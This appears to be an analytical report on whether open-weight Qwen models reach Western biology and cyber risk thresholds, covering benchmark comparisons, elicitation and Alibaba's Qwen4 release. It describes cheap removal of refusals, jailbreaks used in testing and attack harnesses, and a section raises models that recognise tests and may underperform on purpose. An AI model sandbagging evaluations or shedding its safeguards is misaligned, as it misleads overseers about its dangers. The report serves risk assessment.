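| Long-form questions on biological threats | 76.8 | 0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | About 20 |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 22.1 | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 54 |
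| TroubleshootingBench | 16.7 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

According to the paper, the fully trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, so at least one figure in that row is slightly wrong.

Removing refusals greatly changed the score on the long-form questions, all of which gpt-oss had refused. It changed the other scores by at most four points, and the largest of those changes was a decrease. The browser added 0.9 to 8.4 points, and the biology training added 0.3 to 4.6.

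If Qwen3 Thinking gained as much as gpt-oss from the browser and the training together, it would score about 76.5 per cent on tacit knowledge and 85.8 per cent on the long-form questions. Its troubleshooting scores would be 27.8 and 18.7 per cent, still far below the experts'. These estimates are rough, because Alibaba trained Qwen differently and Qwen might gain more or less.

Even without those additions, OpenAI judged Qwen3 Thinking "competitive" with the fully trained gpt-oss in biology. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion, because strong rivals supported its argument that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. But it chose not to retrain the rivals, which made them look weaker, so that interest probably didn't inflate Qwen's scores.

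The cyber training achieved much less. It used 264 capture-the-flag tasks and raised the score on professional-level tasks only slightly, within the margin of error. No version completed a cyber range without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model mostly failed for general reasons, such as losing time to slow commands or stopping too soon, and it didn't try to use its browser in 74 per cent of attempts. OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3 on cyber tasks, so the study has no cyber score for Qwen.

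METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before OpenAI released gpt-oss (METR, 2025). OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including most of those on elicitation. OpenAI did not publish its criteria for rating a model High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them, so outsiders cannot apply the same test to Qwen.

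METR's review also left out the possibility that a better-resourced group, such as a biology start-up, might retrain the model heavily and publish the result for others to build on. This is a serious omission for Qwen, which has very many derivatives.

The study's cyber conclusion was soon out of date. In August 2025, OpenAI judged every model it had evaluated to be clearly below its High level for cyber. By July 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI was treating even the cheapest of its three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cyber and biology.

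### What later studies did with newer open models

No 2026 study seems to have repeated the whole exercise on a Qwen model. Several have covered the first step, removing refusals, which anyone with the weights can do.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, the July 2025 study that tested small Qwen2.5 models on WMDP, offers a way to estimate the effect. It calculates effective capability by multiplying a model's accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions by the share of dangerous requests the model answers, which is the same form as the simple Risk Index formula.

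Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 51 per cent on WMDP's biology questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 75. If each answered a hypothetical 20 per cent of dangerous requests, their effective capability (the score multiplied by the share answered) would be about 10 and 15. Removing refusals would raise these figures to 51 and 75, a gain of 41 points for the smaller model and 60 for the larger. In their measurements of Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3, the researchers also found that larger models gained more effective capability when refusals were removed.

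Alibaba's own safety tests of Qwen2.5 covered subjects such as fraud and privacy. As far as the researchers could tell, Alibaba did not try to break the model's refusals.

*TamperBench* (2026) altered 21 models, including Qwen3 models, in various ways and rated the harmfulness of their replies from 0 to 1. In the worst case, Qwen3-4B scored 0.85, and the base version, from before Alibaba trained it to act as an assistant, scored 0.89. Three other small Qwen3 models showed a similar pattern, so Alibaba's later training seems to have given them very little protection against tampering.

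Developers have no good remedy yet. One defence that *TamperBench* examined lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12 but also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18. Few developers would release a model that had lost so much general knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes research on safety tools for open weights as limited.

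Removing refusals can also be cheap. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* quotes a study in which an expert cut the refusals of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on standard tests from 100 per cent to 5 per cent. This took about ten hours and less than $500 of computing, and the model kept nearly all its capabilities. Kimi K2.5 is very large, so Qwen3.8-Max's size alone may not prevent someone from removing its refusals.

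Some open models rarely refuse dangerous requests, so removing their refusals should raise capability scores only a little. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Recent Qwen models also answered most of the dangerous requests in BioTIER. It is less clear how much skill further training could add.

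Other 2026 studies tested models mainly through prompts. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested 14 models this way, including Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point tested 27 models, including two versions with their guardrails removed. It asked each question once, with no follow-up, and calls its figures lower bounds.

OpenAI's imagined attacker needed a lot of expertise, but attackers may now need less. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI coding assistants reduce the skill a person needs to train a model further. Its evidence comes from specialised biology models, which differ from Qwen in design and training data.

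### Prompts, budgets and hosting

A user can also get better results from a model without changing it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.AI had supplied. CAISI reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores before relying on its own, to rule out other mistakes in its set-up. Anyone testing Qwen could do the same. AISI did no special elicitation in its July 2026 cyber tests and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models as a result.

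Jailbreaks are an imperfect substitute for removing a model's refusals. OpenAI needed them to get Qwen3 Thinking to answer the long-form biology questions. But CAISI found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed, so a score obtained with them may still understate a model's ability.

Extra attempts help less when a model keeps failing for the same reason. OpenAI modelled this for capture-the-flag tasks with

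P = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

P is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are. If p is 10 per cent and the attempts are fully independent (α = 1), a 75 per cent chance of success takes 14 attempts. If α is 0.5, it takes 174. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to reach 75 per cent on professional-level tasks.

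An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of a program for flaws, but the attempts would probably attract attention on a live network. More recent models can also make better use of a large budget within a single attempt, as the results on the 32-step cyber range showed. A small-budget test may therefore understate a 2026 Qwen model's capabilities by more than OpenAI's results for gpt-oss suggest.

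Where the model runs also affects the result, because a host's filters and monitoring do not come with the downloaded weights. CAISI warns that tests through a developer's service might give different results from its own. For Qwen3.8-Max, any filters on Alibaba's service would lower a capability score, while the service's built-in tools could raise it above what the downloaded model achieves alone.

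### Scores that overstate ability

A simple formula shows how much memorised test questions could raise a score. Let s be a model's measured score, m the share of questions it memorised and a the share of the others that it answers correctly:

s = m + (1 − m)a

Qwen3-32B scored 83.4 per cent on WMDP's biology questions in the Shanghai tests. If it had memorised a tenth of them, its score on the rest would be 81.6. That score would fall to the experts' 60.5 only if it had memorised about 58 per cent of the questions. Memorising a modest share therefore doesn't explain why Qwen beat the experts on this test, though it could easily reverse a two-point difference between models.

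Derivatives of Qwen are harder to assess. OpenAI trained its worst-case model on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and on BioLP-bench, so neither was a fair test of that model. Someone who adapts Qwen for biology might do the same, and high scores on those tests would then be very weak evidence of the adapted model's capability.

Unpublished questions are the best safeguard against contamination, and OpenAI gave Qwen3 Thinking some from TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished protocols. Qwen achieved 46 per cent of the expert score on that test and 41 per cent on ProtocolQA, whose protocols are public. If it had memorised many of the published protocols, it would probably have come closer to the experts on ProtocolQA. The tests differ in other ways, so this is only mild evidence that contamination did not inflate Qwen's result.

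In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 12 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on a public software test and 19 behind on a private one that CAISI wrote. The private test may simply be harder, but contamination of the public test could explain part of the difference. In Lebovic's security tests, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B also did much worse on unpublished flaws than its public scores suggested, so its public cyber scores may overstate its ability.

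A model with internet access can also look up the answers. OpenAI blocked websites that contained them. In biology, it used a classifier to flag possible cheating and checked the flagged attempts by hand. Qwen3 Thinking had no browser, so it cannot have raised its scores this way. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes searched for answers, but Concordia AI found few exact shortcuts.

When a model looks up answers during a test, its score overstates how well it would handle new problems. The score is less misleading about known problems, because an attacker can search the web too. A model that finds a published method for exploiting an old flaw and applies it correctly has still helped the attacker.

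Multiple-choice questions can inflate scores much more. In the Shanghai tests, Qwen3-32B scored 63.0 per cent on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA and DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require answers in the model's own words. Qwen3 Thinking, which is newer and much larger than Qwen3-32B, scored 22.1 on these, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.8. Experts also found this version harder, with a median of 42 per cent compared with 79 on the original, but their score fell by about half while the models' scores fell by about two-thirds.

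The Shanghai rating for biological troubleshooting relies partly on the multiple-choice version, so it probably overstates Qwen3-32B's practical knowledge. Even so, the model was in the green zone.

Short written answers don't test practical ability. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI help outscored trained experts on several benchmarks. This benefit was far larger than the one Active Site found in the laboratory.

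### Models that recognise a test

If Qwen recognises that it is being tested, it might deliberately do badly on a capability test or refuse more often than usual on a refusal test, and either would make it look safer than it is.

Concordia AI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro often recognised evaluations, but it did not single out biological or cyber tests, and the result may not apply to Qwen. Recognition also doesn't prove underperformance, since a model can recognise a test and still perform as well as it can.

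Further training can partly check whether a test score understates a model's ability. If a model has an ability but does not use it in testing, a short period of training that rewards correct answers should bring out much of that ability and raise the score sharply. OpenAI's biology training raised the scores of gpt-oss by less than five points, which is mild evidence that the earlier scores had not understated the model's ability by much. Without a similar experiment on Qwen, a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out.

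## Whether an open Qwen release has crossed a Western threshold

No public assessment seems to place a Qwen model, by name, at any of the levels that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use. Nobody is responsible for doing so. Each company's policy covers only its own models, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk leaves out open ones. Government testers at CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber, but did not assign it a level under any company's policy. CAISI has published no such comparison for Qwen.

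The closest thing to a verdict on Qwen came in August 2025, when OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below the company's High threshold even after deliberately harmful retraining. OpenAI also judged Qwen3 Thinking "competitive" with the retrained model in biology. If the two were about equal, Qwen3 Thinking was also below High.

The cut-offs OpenAI uses to rule out High capability, published with GPT-6 Astra's results, support this. Qwen3 Thinking fell below the cut-off on all three tests for which it has a comparable score: 22.1 per cent against 54 on laboratory protocols, 16.7 against 36.4 on TroubleshootingBench and 67.8 against 80 on tacit knowledge. It would still fall below all three if it gained as much from a browser and extra training as gpt-oss did. OpenAI may have changed the tacit-knowledge test since Qwen3 was tested, but the gaps on the other two are wide.

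The open Qwen models of mid-2025 had therefore probably not reached OpenAI's High level for biology. The 2026 models are much stronger, and no published results show how they do on those three tests. Whether they have reached the High level has to be judged by matched comparison, using a model with similar scores whose threshold status is known.

### The matched comparison

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

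1. A Western developer placed one of its own models at a level.
2. An open Qwen model scores as high on the same tests.
3. By its own standards, the developer would have to place the Qwen model there too.

Comparing an open Qwen release with a Western company's model avoids the need to agree on how much uplift is too much, because the company has already made that decision about its own model. But companies do not use scores alone to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

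Several placements were precautionary, including those of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 for biology. The company could not rule the level out, so an equally strong Qwen model inherits only the company's doubt. An invented example shows how little that doubt can mean. Suppose half of all leading models could really help a novice make a weapon. A set of tests puts 95 per cent of those models over the line, along with 60 per cent of the harmless ones. The chance that a model over the line has the ability is

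(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.61

A model that scores below the line has an 11 per cent chance of having the ability, so a low score on such tests is good evidence that a model lacks it. A high score raises the chance only from 50 per cent to about 60 per cent.

This weakens the argument less if the question is whether OpenAI would want safeguards for a model like Qwen3.8-Max. A company may apply safeguards just because it is unsure whether a model has reached a capability level, so a matched comparison can show that OpenAI would want them without showing that the model can do what the level describes.

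Whether a Qwen model has crossed a threshold also depends on which company's threshold is used. In November 2025, Anthropic applied its lower chemical and biological level to Claude Opus 4.5, while Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below its own CBRN level. A Qwen model as capable as both models would need special safeguards under Anthropic's standards but not Google's.

The second premise depends on testers making a similar effort with both models, which they rarely do. For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 American and Chinese models attack a live company network, each with only a command line. Claude Mythos came first. Booz Allen then gave the model it had ranked 15th an attack harness, software that connects a model to tools and memory, and that model matched Claude Mythos, as Constantin reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*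 (2026). Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and urges it to invest in AI for attack as well as defence, so it has some interest in dramatic results. Still, if supporting software can raise a model 14 places, it may explain most of the gap between a Western model that has it and a Qwen model that doesn't.

Weak elicitation understates Qwen's capabilities, so correcting it would strengthen the case that Qwen has crossed a threshold. Test questions that Qwen has already seen inflate its scores, so a match on public benchmarks alone might not reflect equal capability.

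Even in a fair comparison, models with equal scores may not provide equal uplift, which is what most of the levels describe. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the virology test but seemed slightly less useful to people in Anthropic's trial. If two successive models from one company can rank differently on the test and in the trial, a Qwen model and a GPT model with the same score may differ more in usefulness. For example, one may be better at noticing that a beginner has misunderstood an instruction, which a written test would not measure.

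OpenAI's policy uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, so under that policy it doesn't matter whether other open models are just as good as Qwen. Google DeepMind can take similar public models into account, so it would probably give some weight to the common argument that Qwen adds nothing to what those models already offer.

### Biology

The strongest open Qwen model with biological results is Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026. Its nearest Western equivalents are GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treats as High. Qwen3.8-Max scored within about a point of GPT-5.6 Sol on routine laboratory methods and 4.7 points behind GPT-5.5 on human pathogens.

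The pathogen test has only 100 questions, so the match is loose. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.049² + 0.048²) ≈ 0.069

The 95 per cent interval for the true difference then runs from Qwen being about 9 points ahead to about 18 points behind. The real interval is probably narrower because both models took the same test, but the result is compatible with anything from a tie to a substantial gap.

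Qwen3.8-Max was clearly behind only on rare specialist knowledge. This gap matters little for OpenAI's High level, which concerns novices and known threats. It matters much more for OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's upper level, which concern new weapons. Neither company has announced that any of its models has reached those levels in biology, so Qwen can't be compared with a model known to have reached them.

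OpenAI's own cutoff on the virology test is 31 per cent. Qwen3.8-Max's exact score is not known, only that it was below 52 per cent on the text questions. Judging by how well it did on the two neighbouring tests, it probably scored above 31. If it did, the virology test cannot rule out a High rating.

The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max also cannot take images as input. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know how to describe what is in the dish. They can show GPT-5.5 a photograph, but Qwen3.8-Max would need a written description. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B could provide one, since *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that its open weights include all of the model's abilities. The description would probably omit some important details.

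Even so, OpenAI would probably treat Qwen3.8-Max as High in biology if the model were its own. By July 2026 it had given that label to the cheapest of its three GPT-5.6 models, so a model does not have to be the best available to receive it. It is harder to judge whether Qwen3.8-Max reaches Anthropic's lower level, because Anthropic relied partly on uplift trials and nobody has published one for Qwen.

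### Chemistry

The matched comparison does not work for chemistry, because no Western model appears to have reached a level on chemical results alone. OpenAI and Anthropic each combine chemical and biological weapons in one level, and the published evidence for placing models at that level is mostly biological. All four tests behind GPT-6 Astra's High rating concern biology.

Qwen3.8-Max scored at most 77 per cent, without reasoning, on WMDP's chemistry questions, the one widely used test. The nearest match is Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 79.4 per cent. Google DeepMind later judged the more capable Gemini 3 Pro to be below its CBRN level, so the comparison suggests, if anything, that Qwen3.8-Max is below it too. This comparison deserves little weight, because scores on the test no longer track general progress.

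OpenAI uses a single set of levels for biological and chemical capability. If it treated Qwen3.8-Max as High because of its virology, the label would be "biological and chemical", and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that someone had also made a finding about chemical weapons.

### Cyber

Qwen3.8-Max is presumably the strongest open Qwen model in cyber too, but it has no published score on a test that would allow comparison with a Western model. The best direct evidence is for the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which beat Claude Opus 4.6 in some of Lebovic's ten scenarios. Anthropic has no cyber level, so matching Opus 4.6 does not by itself show that a model has crossed a Western threshold.

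Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's similarity to Opus 4.6 does not establish that it would also count as High in cyber under OpenAI's framework. GPT-5.3-Codex seems to be the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber, and AISI found GLM-5.2 similar to both GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 on its short tasks. But even if Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-5.3-Codex each scored within five points of Opus 4.6, they could be ten points apart. The comparisons also come from different testers using different tasks, and no open Qwen model has a published result on the 32-step cyber range to compare with GPT-5.3-Codex's.

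OpenAI's definition of High covers automating the discovery and use of security flaws, and the small Qwen model's successes in Lebovic's test are at least the kind of thing it describes. Ten scenarios are too few to tell whether the model does this reliably enough to let an attacker scale up operations.

According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was probably ahead of every other open-weight model in cyber when Z.AI released it on 16 June 2026, and AISI also ranked it first at the time of its own tests. The open Qwen models then available, up to the Qwen3.6 series, therefore probably had weaker cyber capabilities than GLM-5.2.

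GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, which puts the ceiling roughly at OpenAI's High level, so a Qwen model slightly below it might fall on either side of that threshold. The ceiling is much more useful for Critical. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench in July, against an average of 76.2 for the leading American models. GPT-6 Astra, the only model that OpenAI has placed at Critical, scored 100. An open Qwen model from before June could hardly have reached Critical.

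This upper bound has two weaknesses. First, CAISI qualified its judgement with "probably" and did not base it on any published cyber result for Qwen. Second, the ranking compares models on roughly equal terms, but attackers can add whatever they like to a model. Given Booz Allen's experiment with the harness, an upper bound on a model's capability is a poor estimate of what a skilled person could build around it.

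In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) interprets Booz Allen's updated charts as showing that GLM-5.2 sometimes completed the whole intrusion, though not reliably. Sanabria objects that the index leaves out costs and that its tests probably had no active defenders. If the interpretation is right, GLM-5.2's results put a somewhat higher upper limit on the older Qwen models' capabilities than its 11 steps on AISI's range suggest.

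**Later open Qwen releases.** Qwen3.8-Max came out after the June judgement, so the GLM-5.2 ceiling does not apply to it. The next candidate for a ceiling is GLM-5.3, also released in August. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it leads the open models on Epoch AI's cyber index and puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February 2026, about when OpenAI first treated a model as High. By this measure, the ceiling had barely moved relative to the High threshold. Anthropic's researchers rated GLM-5.3 higher, close to Mythos Preview at building attacks, which would put the ceiling well above High.

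By winter the best open-weight model was more capable still. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, covers three new ranges with stronger defences. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and AISI calls it the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The best open-weight model is now so far above High that a Qwen model's being weaker is no evidence that it falls below High.

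The remaining argument that Qwen3.8-Max crossed a Western threshold is based on timing. If AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months held, the best open models in August would match closed models released between January and April, including GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5. If Qwen3.8-Max was close to the best open models in cyber, it was probably at OpenAI's High level, but no published test shows that it was.

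### Why the Chinese ratings do not settle it

Shanghai AI Laboratory put all six Qwen models in its 2025 study in the yellow zone for biological and chemical knowledge. This does not establish that any of them crossed a Western threshold, because the zones depend partly on refusals, while Western levels describe ability before safeguards. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, is in the yellow zone for biological knowledge although it found the planted mistake in only 8.9 per cent of laboratory protocols, and it seems very unlikely that OpenAI would treat that model as High.

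The yellow line for cyber, which corresponds to solving more than 40 per cent of Cybench, is well below OpenAI's High level. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss solved 49.5 per cent and GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent, and OpenAI considered both models to be below High. CAISI's set-up differed from Shanghai's, but that can hardly explain why GPT-5 scored more than 30 points above the line.

A low score on Concordia AI's Risk Index does not necessarily mean that a model is below a Western threshold. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low indices in Concordia's 2025 report, although OpenAI and Anthropic had by then placed models from those families at levels that require special safeguards. Only the Capability Score used in the index is relevant to whether a model has reached a Western threshold.

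### Two readings of the evidence

There is a good case from biology that an open Qwen model has already passed a threshold. Qwen3.8-Max far outscores experts on written tests of practical laboratory knowledge and roughly matches models that OpenAI treats as High. The testers used it as released, so a determined user could get more out of it. No published result would let OpenAI or Anthropic rule out that it has reached the threshold. The filters and monitoring they would normally add do not work on a downloaded copy.

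A sceptic can accept all of these scores and still reject the conclusion. The High label is a claim about what a novice can achieve with a model's help, and in the one large laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 made a small and uncertain difference. OpenAI describes even GPT-5.5's biological uplift as "modest". On this view, a written test measures what a model knows but can't show whether it changes what anyone can do, so the label is doubtful for the GPT model and also for Qwen.

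The first reading is the more convincing prediction of how OpenAI would classify Qwen3.8-Max. The sceptic is right that nobody knows whether the model would help a real novice get any further, and more multiple-choice results will not change that. An uplift trial with Qwen would be far more informative, particularly if some participants were trained biologists.

The sceptic's simpler point about cyber is that the important test results do not exist. The cyber question would be cheap to settle, unlike the biological one. A full run of GLM-5.2 on AISI's 32-step range cost about $46, so ten runs of Qwen3.8-Max at similar prices would cost less than $500, not counting the range itself.

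### Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 and kept the weights closed. According to Stan, Alibaba said it had removed training data meant to improve attack skills, kept data for defensive work such as finding and fixing flaws, and added safety training against CBRN risks.

*Alibaba lanza Qwen4-Max con 2,4 billones de parámetros* (Maldonado, 2026) describes the filtering as a way to remove offensive capabilities. That overstates what removing data can achieve. A model that learns to find flaws so it can fix them has also learned the first step of an attack, and strong general programming skill supplies much of the rest. No published outside test seems to show whether the filtering made Qwen4-Max worse at hacking, or by how much.

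Stan links the measures to scrutiny of earlier Qwen models, including Cohere's report in October of an attempted upload to Beijing. That incident is unlikely to be the cause, because a limited preview of Qwen4-Max opened on 11 November, at most six weeks after the report, and developers normally choose most of their training data long before a preview. Alibaba could have changed the last stage of training in response, or it could have been reacting to cyber incidents earlier in the year that involved other companies' models.

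Alibaba does not seem to have given a reason for withholding the weights. Its launch post does not mention opening the Max model, only that smaller Qwen4 models will follow as open source, according to a detailed summary on a Korean programming forum (박정환, 2026, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*).

Safety is a possible motive. In July, the US-China technology researcher Mark Witzke told Shen (2026) that China might come to see models with risks like those of Mythos as too dangerous to release, especially in open form. But he was speaking about China in general, four months before the launch.

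Alibaba is at least as likely to have kept Qwen4-Max's weights closed for commercial reasons. The licence for Qwen3.8-Max already required a separate agreement from any company earning more than $50 million a year from a hosted model service or coding assistant built on it, which suggests that Alibaba was worried about rivals selling its work. Closed weights had also been normal for the Max line before August. The decision is therefore weak evidence that Alibaba believed Qwen4-Max had reached a dangerous level of capability.

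Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that the smaller versions would be available soon. Alibaba released the weights of one, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). It is the first open model of the Qwen4 series, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), and runs in 18 gigabytes of memory. It scored 25 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's general index, five points more than Qwen3.8-27B, and beat the much larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on six of 12 published tests.

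These are general scores, and they are not evidence that the new model is better at cyberattacks or virology than Qwen3.8-Max. It matters to the threshold question more for its training. The launch post promised that the smaller models would share Qwen4-Max's lineage and training techniques, which may or may not include the filtered data.

Of the two safety measures, leaving attack data out of the training set would last longer in an open model than refusing CBRN questions. A user can easily train away the refusals, but replacing the missing data means finding some and training the model on it, which takes more work and skill. Comparing Qwen4-35B-A3B with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on Lebovic's unpublished flaws would be a reasonable first check, since the two are the same size and the older model did surprisingly well.
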